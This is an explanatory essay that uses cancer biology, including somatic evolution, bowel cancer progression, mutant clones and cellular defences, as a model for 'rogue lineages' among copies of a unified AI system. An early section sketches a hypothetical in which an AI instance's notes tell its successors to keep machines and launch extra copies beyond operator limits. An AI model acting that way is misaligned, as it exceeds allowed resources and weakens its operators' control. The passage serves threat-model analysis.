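# Cancer as a Model for Rogue Lineages in a Unified AI System

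## What is a rogue lineage, in a body and among copies of an AI?

A rogue lineage is a line of descent that multiplies, or takes resources, against the rules of the larger system it belongs to. The familiar case is cancer. A body's cells descend from a single cell and work for one organism, but occasionally one of them founds a line that grows and harms the body. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect something similar among thousands or millions of copies of one AI program, all of which their designers mean to serve one goal. Cells and programs have little in common, but they can be compared because in both populations new members arise from old ones and may inherit their distinctive traits.

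### The body as a clone

Every human body starts as one fertilized egg, which divides in two, then four, and so on. *The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells, a 60-kilogram woman about 28 trillion and a ten-year-old child about 17 trillion. About 29 trillion of the man's cells are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and cannot divide. The other 7 trillion or so have a nucleus containing DNA. These figures are rough, and counts for a single tissue commonly differ two- to fourfold between studies. It takes only 43 doublings to turn one cell into nearly 9 trillion.

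Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA, about six billion letters, and each daughter cell receives a full set. The copying is very accurate, but some errors escape repair. These errors are mutations, and the cell's descendants inherit them. A clone is a group of cells that descend from one cell and share its mutations. In this sense the whole body is a clone that descends from the fertilized egg. It contains many smaller clones, which differ by the mutations that arose after the egg began to divide.

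Common descent helps explain why the body's trillions of cells cooperate. Most of them are somatic cells, meaning cells outside the line that produces eggs and sperm, and apart from a few contagious cancers, their descendants die when the body does. But the body's eggs or sperm carry DNA almost identical to a skin cell's, so the skin cell's genes reach the next generation through the work it does for the body. Biologists class the origin of such bodies among the major transitions in individuality, which *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes as events in which independent entities became components of a new unit.

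### How a slightly faster cell type takes over

Natural selection needs three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (unequal reproduction). Any population that meets all three will evolve, including the cells of a body. Their evolution, called somatic evolution, changes the mix of cells within one body during its lifetime. A lifetime is long by a cell's standards. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Athena Aktipis on why cancer is actually one of the fundamental phenomena*, Aktipis, a psychologist and cancer researcher, suggests that one day for a cell corresponds to at least ten years for a person.

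A small example shows how the three conditions work together. A patch of tissue has 10,000 cells. An ordinary cell leaves an average of 1.0 descendants per generation, just enough to replace itself, but 100 of the cells carry a mutation that raises their average to 1.1. After each generation, the tissue sheds surplus cells, regardless of type, until 10,000 remain.

| Generation | Ordinary cells | Faster cells | Share of faster cells |
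|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 9,745 | 255 | 3% |
| 20 | 9,364 | 636 | 6% |
| 30 | 8,502 | 1,498 | 15% |
| 40 | 6,863 | 3,137 | 31% |
| 50 | 4,575 | 5,425 | 54% |
| 100 | 71 | 9,929 | 99% |

The arithmetic is that of compound interest. Each generation multiplies the ratio of faster to ordinary cells by 1.1, so after *t* generations the ratio is

(100 ÷ 9,900) × 1.1^*t*.

Since 1.1^50 is about 117, a type that began as one cell in a hundred is in the majority by generation 50. An observer would have noticed very little for the first 20 generations. By generation 50, the ordinary cells have lost more than half their number, not through any defect but because they shared a fixed space with a type that multiplied faster. If the tissue renews itself once a week, the faster type makes up half the cells in just under a year. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, this takes about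 462 generations, or nearly nine years, which is still well within a human life.

All three conditions have to hold. If the mutation had no effect on division, the mutant share would stay near 1%. It would also stay there if daughter cells did not inherit the faster rate and every new cell had the same 1% chance of being fast, regardless of its parent. The faster cells would still leave more offspring, but those offspring would be no more likely to be fast than any other new cells, so the advantage could not build up.

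The table shows averages, but the fate of a new mutation also depends heavily on luck. Suppose a faster cell divides in two with probability 0.55 and dies with probability 0.45, which gives the same average of 1.1. Let *q* be the chance that one such cell's line eventually dies out. Either the founder dies at once, or it divides and both daughters' lines die out later, so *q* = 0.45 + 0.55*q*². The solution below 1 is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%. Most mutants with such an advantage therefore disappear before anyone could notice them. The example avoided this problem by starting with a hundred faster cells. In a body, a new mutation starts in a single cell, but the body has a great many cells and decades in which to produce more mutants.

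### Selection at two levels

Cells that multiply faster become a danger when the trait that speeds them up also harms the body. It often does, because a body depends on its cells' restraint. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, list five kinds of cooperation that hold a multicellular organism together. Cells refrain from dividing, die when they should, share the body's work, pass resources around, and maintain the material that surrounds them. They define cheating as a breakdown of these shared rules that gives the cheating cell a reproductive advantage. The word doesn't imply intent. A cell that keeps dividing despite a signal to stop just leaves more descendants than one that stops.

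Rogue lineages can also arise in plants. A saguaro cactus grows from cells at its tips, and mutations there can make those cells proliferate until the tip fans out into a broad crest. The mutant cells leave more descendants within the plant, but as Aktipis explains in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, crested cacti often flower poorly, which impairs their reproduction, and are more vulnerable to disease and injury.

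Biologists describe this as selection at two levels. Within a body, selection favors the cells that multiply fastest. Between bodies, selection acts on the survival and reproduction of whole organisms, and it favors those that keep such cells in check. Selection among cells can go through hundreds of generations in one lifetime, but it normally ends when the body dies, and whatever the winning cells had gained is lost. The next body starts from a single cell, which carries none of the mutations that had built up in its parents' skin or gut. Selection between bodies is slower, but a change in the DNA of eggs or sperm that makes every cell a little more restrained can pass down through thousands of generations.

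Animals evolved their defenses against cancer through that history. These defenses have gaps because the animals' ancestors only had to hold cancer off long enough to reproduce and raise their young.

### Weights, instances and saved states

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. Once training has set the weights, a computer can copy them exactly, like any other file, and as many copies can run as there are machines to hold them.

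An instance is one running copy of a model. It has its own inputs and its own working memory, such as the text of the conversation or task in front of it, so two instances can behave differently even though their weights are the same. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what in a language model might count as a mind, illustrates this with a character named Chanda, whose captors run many instances of him at once to make him write more code. Each instance starts without remembering earlier runs or knowing about the others, yet all have the same skills, temperament and values. Instances that run side by side can also hold contradictory beliefs.

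A saved state is a stored version of an AI system from which an operator can start fresh copies. It may contain only the weights, perhaps from partway through training, or it may also include what an instance has picked up since, such as notes or a record of its work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered saved states of brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. An operator could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Every copy would begin with the same motives and loyalties. Different experiences might then make the copies diverge, so Shulman proposed that they agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could drift.

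In the comparison with cancer, a lineage is an ancestor and all its descendants, whether cells or AI copies. The forum post *models differ in identity propensities* instead uses "lineage" for a family of models across successive versions, and calls all the instances running at one time a "collective". One AI instance descends from another if it starts from the other's saved state, or if the other launched it and passed on its instructions or notes. If an operator starts a thousand instances from one file, those instances are siblings with a common ancestor. If they start further instances, the family tree branches as a tree of cells does.

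A rogue lineage of AI copies could begin with an ordinary entry in one instance's working notes. The instance might write that its successors should keep their machines after a job is finished and start a few extra copies in case of failure. If the successors followed these instructions and passed them on, the lineage would exceed the limits its operators had set on machines and copies, even if no instance in it wanted to rebel. Whether such lineages would then evolve as cells do depends on how far AI copies meet the three conditions for selection.

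### Unified AI systems and singletons

A unified AI system is a large number of AI instances that are supposed to serve one goal. Ten thousand copies of a model working on a company's software is a small one. In the largest systems, the goal might be to run an entire civilization.

At that end of the scale, the idea overlaps with an older one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine might be a singleton, but so might a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that contains an enormous variety of independent agents, each with its own aims, as a liberal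 democracy does.

Some unified AI systems, such as the company's ten thousand copies, are nowhere near being singletons, though others could be. A singleton also need not be an AI system, since a world republic with human officials would qualify. The difference matters because Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the power to prevent internal threats, so a world order that could not stop a serious rogue lineage would no longer be one. Unified AI systems may or may not have that power, so it is more useful to ask whether their copies, which serve one goal, would produce lineages that escape it, as the cells of one body sometimes do.

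The comparison has appeared in essays and forum posts, and by 2026 in research papers. One forum post, *thought cancer in autonomous swarms*, describes hypothetical robots that build other robots and abandon the common goal. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats "robot cancer" as no problem for now, because engineers give the parts of their machines very little autonomy, but notes that this could change. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, uses the body's controls over cell reproduction to work out mathematical safety conditions for AI agents that create their own successors.

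The forum post *superintelligence is cancer* makes a different claim with a similar analogy. It likens a superintelligent AI as a whole to a tumor that destroys the life around it, with the world as the body. In the comparison with rogue lineages, the AI system is the body, and the danger comes from its own copies.

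## How does a line of cells become a cancer?

A growth becomes a cancer when its cells break through the membrane that bounds the tissue where they arose or settle in a distant part of the body. This process usually takes decades. One cell acquires a mutation that gives it a slight advantage, its descendants spread, one of them acquires a further mutation, and so on until one line of descendants can invade the surrounding tissue. Biologists understand this process best in the colon and rectum, where doctors can see growths at many stages and remove them.

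### From a healthy gland to bowel cancer

The lining of the colon contains millions of glands called crypts. A handful of stem cells at the bottom of each crypt keep dividing. Their offspring travel up the walls, work for a few days, then die and drop off into the gut. Any mutation that arose in the offspring is lost with them, so only a mutation in a stem cell can start a lasting line of cells.

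Such a line first spreads inside its crypt, where its stem cells may replace the others until the whole crypt descends from the mutant. After that it can grow only if the crypt splits in two. *Clonal biases dictate availability of colonic cancer driver mutations for transformation* (Skoufou-Papoutsaki, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1.1% of crypts split in a year if they carry a mutation that changes no protein, compared with 3.9% if they carry one of the common cancer mutations in a gene called KRAS. The KRAS protein relays signals to grow, and these mutations leave it switched on even when no signal has arrived. Even at 3.9% a year, one crypt becomes only about three in 30 years.

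In the textbook sequence, a different gene, APC, fails first. Its protein helps break down beta-catenin, a substance that keeps cells dividing as stem cells do. Every cell has two copies of APC, one from each parent, and one working copy seems to be enough. Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues found that crypts with a single damaged copy looked normal under the microscope and showed no clear sign of spreading faster than their neighbors. Once the second copy fails, beta-catenin builds up, cells keep dividing when they should mature, and a small benign growth called a polyp forms.

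A polyp makes the later steps much more likely because it increases the number of cells in which they can happen. Suppose the next mutation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising in any one crypt each year. It would take 10,000 years on average to arise in a single mutant crypt, but only ten years in a patch of 1,000. The cell with the new mutation then produces a new clone inside the first. Without this repeated expansion, a long series of rare mutations would hardly ever occur within one lifetime.

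The next change is often in KRAS, which makes the polyp grow larger. Damage to TP53 tends to come later. This gene carries the instructions for p53, a protein that can stop a damaged cell from dividing or trigger its death. Cells that lose p53 can survive with broken chromosomes and pass them on. Eventually some cells dissolve the membrane under the lining and push into the muscle of the bowel wall. From there they can enter blood or lymph vessels, which carry them to the lymph nodes and the liver.

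The step from polyp to invasive cancer typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to the review *Genetic, Epidemiological, Clinical, and Therapeutic Trajectories in Colon and Rectal Cancers*. Jones and colleagues (2008) compared mutations in benign growths, cancers and metastases from the same patients, and estimated that cells in an advanced bowel cancer need less than two years to become able to seed new tumors.

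The mutations occur in a less fixed order than textbooks suggest. Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues simulated how a crypt could acquire mutations in all three genes. Among 80-year-olds, APC had mutated first in 92% of such crypts, but among 50-year-olds, KRAS had mutated first in 43%. These percentages depend on how much of an advantage a crypt gains from losing both copies of APC, which nobody has measured well in the human colon.

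### Why cancer rates climb so steeply with age

If a cancer needs several rare changes, it should be very uncommon in the young and far more common in the old. How much more common depends on the number of changes, and a short calculation gives the relation.

Suppose that a cell turns cancerous after *k* changes, which must happen in a fixed order, and that each has a small chance *u* of happening in a given year. By age *t*, the chance that one particular change has happened is about *ut*, and the chance that all *k* have happened is about (*ut*)^*k*. Only one of the *k*! possible orders is the right one (*k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*), so the chance falls to (*ut*)^*k* ÷ *k*!. In a tissue of *N* cells, the cumulative risk of cancer by age *t*, as long as it stays small, is therefore

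*R*(*t*) ≈ *N* × (*ut*)^*k* ÷ *k*!

Incidence is the rate at which new cancers appear at a given age, which is the slope of that curve:

*I*(*t*) ≈ *N* × *u*^*k* × *t*^(*k*−1) ÷ (*k*−1)!

For any one tissue, everything except *t* is constant, so cumulative risk rises as *t*^*k* and incidence as *t*^(*k*−1). The exponent for incidence is lower by one because the last change has to happen at age *t*, while the earlier ones could have happened at any time before. With seven changes, doubling the age from 35 to 70 multiplies incidence by 2^6, or 64, and cumulative risk by 128. With only one change, incidence would be the same at every age.

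This is the multistage model. Armitage and Doll (1954) compared it with death records from England and Wales for 1950 and 1951 in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*. If a cancer requires *k* changes, the model predicts that a graph of death rate against age, with logarithmic scales on both axes, will be a straight line with a slope of *k* − 1. For cancers of the esophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas between the ages of 25 and 74, the slopes were between 4.97 and 6.48, which would mean about six or seven changes.

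Cancers of the lung, bladder, prostate, breast, ovary and womb did not fit the line. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes that vary over time. Hormone levels change in middle age, for example, and the oldest people in the records had smoked less than the generations after them. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute, since a suitable change in one of the rates can account for many curves.

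The slope is a poor guide to the number of mutations. Armitage and Doll pointed out that fewer stages would give the same curve if one of the rates rose with age, and that deaths from coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer rose with age in a similar way. They didn't assume that the changes were mutations. Three years later, *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) offered an alternative with just two changes. The first starts a growing clone, and the second becomes more likely as the clone grows. Recent estimates for bowel cancer range from three to five changes.

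The model also fails at the oldest ages. It predicts that incidence keeps rising with age, but *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression* reports that incidence peaks at around 80 and then falls.

More fundamentally, the curve for a population may not match the curve for any person in it. *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis* (Yasui and Liu, 2025) examined US records of people who had had cancer in one kidney. The rate of new cancers in the other kidney stayed flat for decades, whatever the patient's age at the first diagnosis. Yasui and Liu therefore suggest that each person's risk climbs for a time and then levels off, sooner in people whose genes or habits predispose them to the disease. The rate for the whole population would then keep rising because more people reach their plateau each year. Their model fitted pancreatic cancer in women about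 equally well with seven, ten or thirteen changes. So the age curve is good evidence that cancer takes more than one step, but we can't use it to work out the number of steps.

### Knudson's two hits and Nowell's evolving clones

Retinoblastoma, a cancer of the retina that affects about one young child in 20,000, gave a cleaner count. *The genetics of retinoblastoma* (Cowell, 1991) explains that children who inherit a tendency to it usually develop several tumors, in both eyes and at an earlier age. Other children typically get a single tumor in one eye.

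In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson explained the difference using only 48 cases, according to the later paper *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes*.

Knudson proposed that a retinal tumor starts when both copies of one gene fail in the same cell. A child who inherits one faulty copy has the first "hit" in every cell, so a tumor requires only one more. In any other child, two separate hits must occur in a single line of cells.

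If a tumor needs only one more random event, the share of future patients not yet diagnosed should shrink by the same fraction each month, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If it needs two, the line should curve. In his lecture *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*, Knudson recalled finding a straight line for patients with tumors in both eyes and a curved one for patients with tumors in one eye. The number of tumors per carrier also fitted a random (Poisson) distribution with a mean of three, which predicts that about 5% of carriers (*e*^−3) should develop no tumors by chance. Cowell gives the actual share as roughly 10%.

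Geneticists later found the gene, now called RB1, and it became the model for tumor-suppressor genes. These genes normally restrain cell division, repair damage or trigger cell death, and their loss helps a cancer grow. APC and TP53 belong to this class, but KRAS does not, because a mutation in one copy is enough to switch its protein on.

Knudson's work and the multistage model addressed how many steps lead to cancer. In 1976 the pathologist Peter Nowell described what happens between those steps. He proposed that most tumors descend from a single cell, that their cells are genetically less stable than normal ones, and that selection among the resulting variants produces increasingly aggressive branches. On this view, a tumor is a varied, evolving population, and Nowell foresaw that treatment could fail if a resistant branch survived it.

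Both mutation and selection shape tumor genomes. Bazykin (2026), in *Deviation from the neutral mutational spectrum in driver genes*, found that in genes where many different mutations can promote cancer, tumors mostly contain the ones that arise most often. In genes where only a few specific mutations can promote cancer, tumors contain those few even when they seldom arise, which is hard to explain without selection.

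### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

For a long time, researchers had to reconstruct the early steps of cancer from finished tumors. Sequencing is now sensitive enough to detect small clones in tissue that looks healthy, and researchers have found a great many.

The first large surprise came from *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015), which sequenced 74 cancer genes in eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people with drooping lids. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) examined tissue that sunlight never reaches, taken from nine deceased organ donors. Cells in the esophagus had about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin, but more of the mutations were in cancer genes. The largest study of this kind up to 2025, *Somatic mutation and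 selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025), used swabs that volunteers took from their own cheeks and mailed in. It estimated that the swabs contained about 62,000 driver mutations, which are mutations that help a cell's line to multiply.

| Study | Tissue | People and samples | Mutations found | Share of tissue with mutant clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martincorena and colleagues, 2015 | Eyelid skin | 4 people, 234 biopsies | 3,760 | 18–32% of cells had a driver mutation |
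| Martincorena and colleagues, 2018 | Esophagus | 9 people, 844 samples | 8,919 | In middle-aged and older donors, 12–80% of cells had a NOTCH1 mutation and 2–37% a TP53 mutation |
| Lawson and colleagues, 2025 | Mouth | 1,042 people, one swab each | 341,682 | 10–20% of cells in older people had a driver mutation |
| Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues, 2026 | Colon | 56 people, 76,800 crypts | 289, in short stretches of five genes | At age 55, about 0.1% of crypts had the commonest FBXW7 driver and 0.04% a common KRAS driver |

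The mutation counts are not comparable because each team read a different amount of DNA with different sensitivity. The shares are more informative, and they vary widely between tissues and with age. In the esophagus, NOTCH1 mutations affected 1–6% of cells in the three donors under 40, but 30–80% in five of the six older donors. NOTCH1 normally helps cells in this kind of lining mature, so a cell that loses it is more likely to keep dividing.

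To tell selection from luck, all four teams compared the number of mutations that change a protein with the number that leave it unchanged. If a gene has more protein-changing mutations than chance alone would produce, the extra ones probably helped their cells spread. By this measure, about 88% of the protein-truncating mutations in the esophagus samples were detectable because selection had expanded the clones carrying them. Clone size by itself is weaker evidence of selection. In the computer model of skin in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution* (Schenck, Kim and colleagues, 2022), many large clones had no advantage and had simply started earlier in life.

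These surveys probably miss some kinds of damage. A US research network is now cataloging mutations in 10 to 15 tissues from 150 donors. OncLive's *Large-Scale Study Advances Detection of DNA Mutations Across the Human Genome* (2026) reports that in the network's first tests, methods that read long stretches of DNA detected about twice as many large changes as the usual short-read methods.

### Why most mutant clones never become cancers

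A middle-aged person may have thousands of mutant clones in a few square centimeters of skin or esophagus, yet most people never develop cancer there. Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a colon crypt with one driver mutation has about a one in three million chance of turning cancerous.

Part of the reason is that one driver mutation is not enough. Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues found no second driver among the genes they tested in three large patches of KRAS-mutant crypts. Most clones are also small, so they have few cells in which the next mutation could arise.

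Some mutations help a clone spread without bringing it closer to cancer. Lawson and colleagues found NOTCH1 mutations in about 10% of mouth cells from people aged 65 to 85 and in 16% of head and neck cancers. By contrast, they found TP53 mutations in 3% of the cells and 69% of the cancers. In the esophagus, NOTCH1 mutations are rarer in cancers than in the healthy lining of older people. The mutation may even be protective. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that it impairs tumor growth. A clone with this mutation could also occupy space that a more dangerous one would otherwise have taken.

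Space eventually limits every clone, because a lining has a fixed area and an expanding clone slows down when it meets equally competitive neighbors. Yasui and Liu think this explains the flat risk they saw in individuals. In their account, a few successful clones fill the tissue in old age, the number of cells one step away from cancer stops growing, and the last step remains very rare. In the example of 10,000 cells, the faster cells also took over their patch, but they never left it. To become a cancer, a clone must also get past the body's defenses, including cell death and the immune system.

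### Cheating on five forms of cooperation

To explain why the winning cells harm the body, Aktipis and colleagues look at what the cells stop doing, because mutation counts don't explain the harm. They describe five forms of cooperation between cells, and each breaks down in a recognizable way.

| Form of cooperation | In a healthy body | In a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Most cells divide rarely or not at all once they have matured | Cells divide without the usual signals |
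| Controlled death | Damaged and surplus cells destroy themselves | These cells survive |
| Division of labor | Cells mature into specialized types | Cells stay immature and the tissue loses its order |
| Sharing of resources | Blood vessels supply all tissues | Tumor cells use more food and cause new vessels to grow toward them |
| Upkeep of surroundings | Cells maintain the protein mesh around them, and the body clears waste | Enzymes and waste from tumor cells destroy the mesh |

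The bowel example fits this scheme fairly well. Loss of APC breaks the limits on division and keeps cells from maturing, loss of TP53 lets damaged cells live, and invasion begins with the destruction of the surrounding mesh. A partial breakdown can be harmless. In eyelid skin, about a quarter of the cells may carry driver mutations while the skin keeps functioning.

Aktipis and colleagues also looked for similar growths in other branches of life, from fungi to red algae. The one failure they found in every form of multicellular life was a breakdown in the division of labor, which appears as disorganized masses of immature cells. They argue that cancer biologists have given this breakdown too little attention.

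The scheme also suggests why tumors spread. In ecology, organisms that exhaust their surroundings come under pressure to move. Aktipis describes in Scientific American a computer model in which cells that consumed resources faster also evolved a greater tendency to migrate. If real tumors behave the same way, invasion could result from overusing resources. But a model can only show that this is possible, and the account is more useful for organizing what biologists know about cancer than for predicting which clone will become cancerous.

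### Is the fault in the cell or in the tissue?

The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein have argued since 1999 for the tissue organization field theory, which holds that cells divide by default unless the tissue around them prevents it. In this theory, cancer begins when communication breaks down between the cells of a lining and the supporting tissue beneath them, and mutations are mostly a by-product rather than the cause.

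Their best-known evidence comes from a 2004 experiment on rats. Maricel Maffini, working with Soto and Sonnenschein, treated the milk-duct cells, the supporting tissue, or both with a chemical that causes cancer, then combined them. Tumors formed only when the supporting tissue had been treated, whether or not the duct cells had. Treated duct cells in untreated tissue grew into normal ducts. If the chemical worked mainly by mutating the duct cells, tumors should have formed when those cells were treated, even if the supporting tissue was not.

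The biologist Michael Levin also traces the problem to lost communication, but he emphasizes electrical signals. Neighboring cells exchange ions and small molecules through channels, and Levin argues that these links let them act together on large tasks such as building an organ. A cell that loses contact goes back to feeding, dividing and moving like a single-celled organism. In his view, the "self" it serves has shrunk from an organ to one cell, and the rest of the body is now part of its environment, but the cell is no more selfish than before.

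In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin injected frog embryos with human cancer genes, which caused tumor-like growths. When they also added ion channels that restored a more normal voltage across the cells' membranes, fewer growths formed, even though the product of the cancer gene was still present.

Two kinds of evidence favor the mutation-and-selection account over these views. If mutations were a by-product, they should not cluster in particular genes more than chance predicts, and people who inherit one should not have a much higher risk. But TP53 mutations occur in over 90% of squamous cancers of the esophagus, and most children who inherit a faulty RB1 gene develop retinoblastoma.

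Cancers without any driver mutation would weaken the case for mutation more than the case for selection. UW Medicine's *Invisible changes in our cells may shape health and disease* (2026) describes changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA and may help drive cancer. Daughter cells can inherit some changes of this kind, so a clone could evolve through them too.

The most direct test of whether the fault lies in the cells or the tissue is to put cancer cells into healthy surroundings, where they should recover only if the tissue was at fault. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee placed cells from a mouse tumor called a teratocarcinoma into early mouse embryos, and the cells contributed to the tissues of normal mice. But teratocarcinomas arise from cells that already resemble those of an embryo, so they may be unusually easy to restore. In most human cancers, cells that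 reach a healthy liver or lung can grow there and destroy it.

The two accounts are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. Healthy tissue restrains many mutant cells, as the clones in skin and esophagus show, and a mutation may be what cuts a cell off from its neighbors. They still disagree about whether a line of cells must go through many rounds of mutation and selection to become dangerous. Nowell holds that it must, while Levin's account implies that a cell could go astray as soon as it lost contact with its neighbors, and could recover if the contact returned. The tadpole experiment partly supports Levin, but its growths were young and came from a single added gene, so they are a weak guide to a human tumor with several driver mutations and decades of selection behind it.

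## What holds cells in check, and why does it sometimes fail?

A mutant cell has to get past several defenses before it can start a cancer. Enzymes correct most errors in its DNA, and if serious damage remains, the cell may stop dividing or destroy itself. Many tissues are laid out so that mutant cells move to the surface, where they die and drop off. Immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that stay. People and animals that lack one of these defenses usually get more cancer, sometimes far more. But all the defenses have gaps, and several depend on the same few genes.

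### Repairing DNA

The enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong letter roughly once in 100,000, which would mean about 60,000 errors every time a human cell divides. They remove about 99% of these as they go. The proteins of a second system, mismatch repair, then bind where two letters fail to pair, cut out the stretch of new strand that contains the error, and fill the gap using the old strand as a template. This removes about 99% of the remaining errors, so a division adds only a handful of mutations. Other systems repair damage that sunlight, chemicals and the cell's own waste products cause between divisions.

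People with Lynch syndrome inherit one faulty copy of a mismatch-repair gene. Fummey, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cancer risk in carriers of Lynch syndrome variants in UK Biobank*, found 830 carriers among 454,756 participants in a British health study. By age 70, an estimated 11.8% of carriers develop bowel cancer, compared with 1.7% of other people. Most carriers don't develop it by that age, probably because their other copy of the gene keeps working in nearly all their cells.

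A cell that loses both copies of a mismatch repair gene doesn't divide any faster as a direct result, but it accumulates further mutations much more quickly. According to *Patterns of Proliferative Activity in the Colonic Crypt* (Zhao and Michor, 2013), about 15% of non-inherited bowel cancers have lost mismatch repair. The other 85% gain and lose chromosomes, or parts of them, at an abnormal rate.

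### Stopping division and destroying damaged cells

DNA repair takes time, and a cell that copies damaged DNA can make the damage permanent. Cells therefore have checkpoints, which are stages in the cycle of growth and division where they stop unless conditions are right.

The retinoblastoma gene, RB1, encodes a protein called RB that controls one of the most important checkpoints. RB binds to the proteins that turn on the genes for copying DNA, which keeps those genes off. When growth signals reach the cell, enzymes attach phosphate groups to RB, RB releases the proteins, and the cell goes on to divide. In a cell without RB, these proteins can stay active even when no growth signal has arrived.

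The p53 protein activates this checkpoint when DNA is damaged. A healthy cell makes p53 all the time and breaks it down within minutes. DNA damage halts the breakdown, so p53 builds up and turns on other genes, including one whose protein blocks the enzymes that would disable RB. The cell then pauses division while it repairs its DNA.

If the damage is too severe, p53 can trigger apoptosis, the cell's orderly self-destruction. The cell's own enzymes cut up its DNA and internal skeleton, the cell breaks into small pieces, and, as CancerQuest's *Apoptosis* explains, nearby cells consume the debris. Excessive growth signals, such as those from a mutated KRAS protein, can set off the same response even if the rest of the cell's DNA is intact. Aktipis and colleagues note that the checks on division are also redundant, so losing one need not free a cell completely.

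The best evidence of how much p53 matters comes from people with Li–Fraumeni syndrome, who inherit one faulty copy of TP53, the gene for p53. *Medical guidelines for Li–Fraumeni syndrome 2019, version 1.1* reports that in 214 affected French families, 22% of carriers had cancer by age 5 and 41% by age 18. In a US group, half the women had developed cancer by age 31 and half the men by age 46. *Whole-body MRI within a surveillance program for carriers* gives a lifetime cancer risk of nearly 100% for women and 73% for men.

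Those figures are probably too high for a typical carrier. *Characterisation of heritable TP53-related cancer syndrome in Sweden* notes that early reports came mainly from families with severe, early disease, and that wider genetic testing has since produced more mixed results. Kast, Rhiem and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotype analysis of families with TP53 germline variants*, add that the risk can be low in families that don't meet the usual clinical criteria. Even so, the Swedish study cites a recent estimate that carriers get cancer at about 24 times the normal rate.

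Mice with no working copy of the p53 gene do even worse. Lawrence Donehower and colleagues bred such mice in 1992. Most looked normal at birth, but about three quarters had tumors by six months of age. Laboratory mice can live for two years or more.

### A limit on the number of divisions

Some damaged cells stay alive but stop dividing for good, a state that biologists call senescence. Damage from radiation or chemicals can cause it, and so can the shortening of telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA that cap the ends of chromosomes.

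The copying enzymes can't copy the very end of a DNA strand, so telomeres lose roughly 50 to 100 letters at each division. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead found that human cells in a dish divide about 50 times and then stop. By that point some telomeres are so short that the cell treats their bare ends as broken DNA, and p53 and RB shut down division.

A limit of fifty divisions can stop a tumor because many cells in a young tumor die, so it needs far more divisions to reach a given size than it would if every cell survived. Each new clone inside it also starts from a cell whose ancestors have already used up part of their allowance. *Molecular damage in cancer* puts a tumor one centimeter across at a billion cells, which would take only 30 doublings if no cells died. Fifty doublings would produce about a million billion cells (2^50).

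A cell that has lost both p53 and RB can keep dividing past the limit. Its unprotected chromosome ends then fuse, and the fused chromosomes break when the cell divides. Most such cells die, but the breakage also causes new mutations, and a rare survivor may switch on telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. Embryos and some stem cells normally use telomerase, but most mature cells make little or none. Telomerase is active in some 85 to 90% of human cancers.

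### A few stem cells and many short-lived ones

In 1975 the molecular biologist John Cairns asked why tissues that renew themselves throughout life don't produce cancers much more often. The gut lining replaces itself every week or so, and each round of division is an opportunity for mutation and selection. Cairns reasoned that long-lived animals must have evolved ways of "preventing free competition between cells" (quoted in Frank 2007, *Dynamics of Cancer*). He expected the strongest protection to be in surface tissues, where most cell division takes place.

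One protection is the division of labor between stem cells, which stay in the tissue, and their short-lived offspring, called transit cells. Suppose a patch of tissue needs 16 new surface cells. If a stem cell produces them one at a time, it must divide 16 times. If each transit cell divides twice more on its way to the surface, the stem cell divides only four times. Only the stem cell's line lasts long enough to build up mutations over the years, and this arrangement means it copies its DNA a quarter as often.

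The reduction in stem cell divisions is much larger in a real gut. A crypt in a mouse's small intestine has four to six stem cells, which divide about once a day, and transit cells divide about six times. Five stem cells can therefore supply 5 × 2^6, or 320, cells a day, close to the crypt's actual output of about 300. Without transit cells, each stem cell would have to divide about 60 times a day.

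The other main protection Cairns described is keeping stem cells in separate compartments, such as crypts, so that a mutant that takes over one can rarely spread to the next. *Colitis-Associated Carcinoma* estimates that an adult colon has about 15 million crypts, each with about 2,000 cells, and that an adult crypt splits about once every 240 years. That is less than half the rate Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues estimated.

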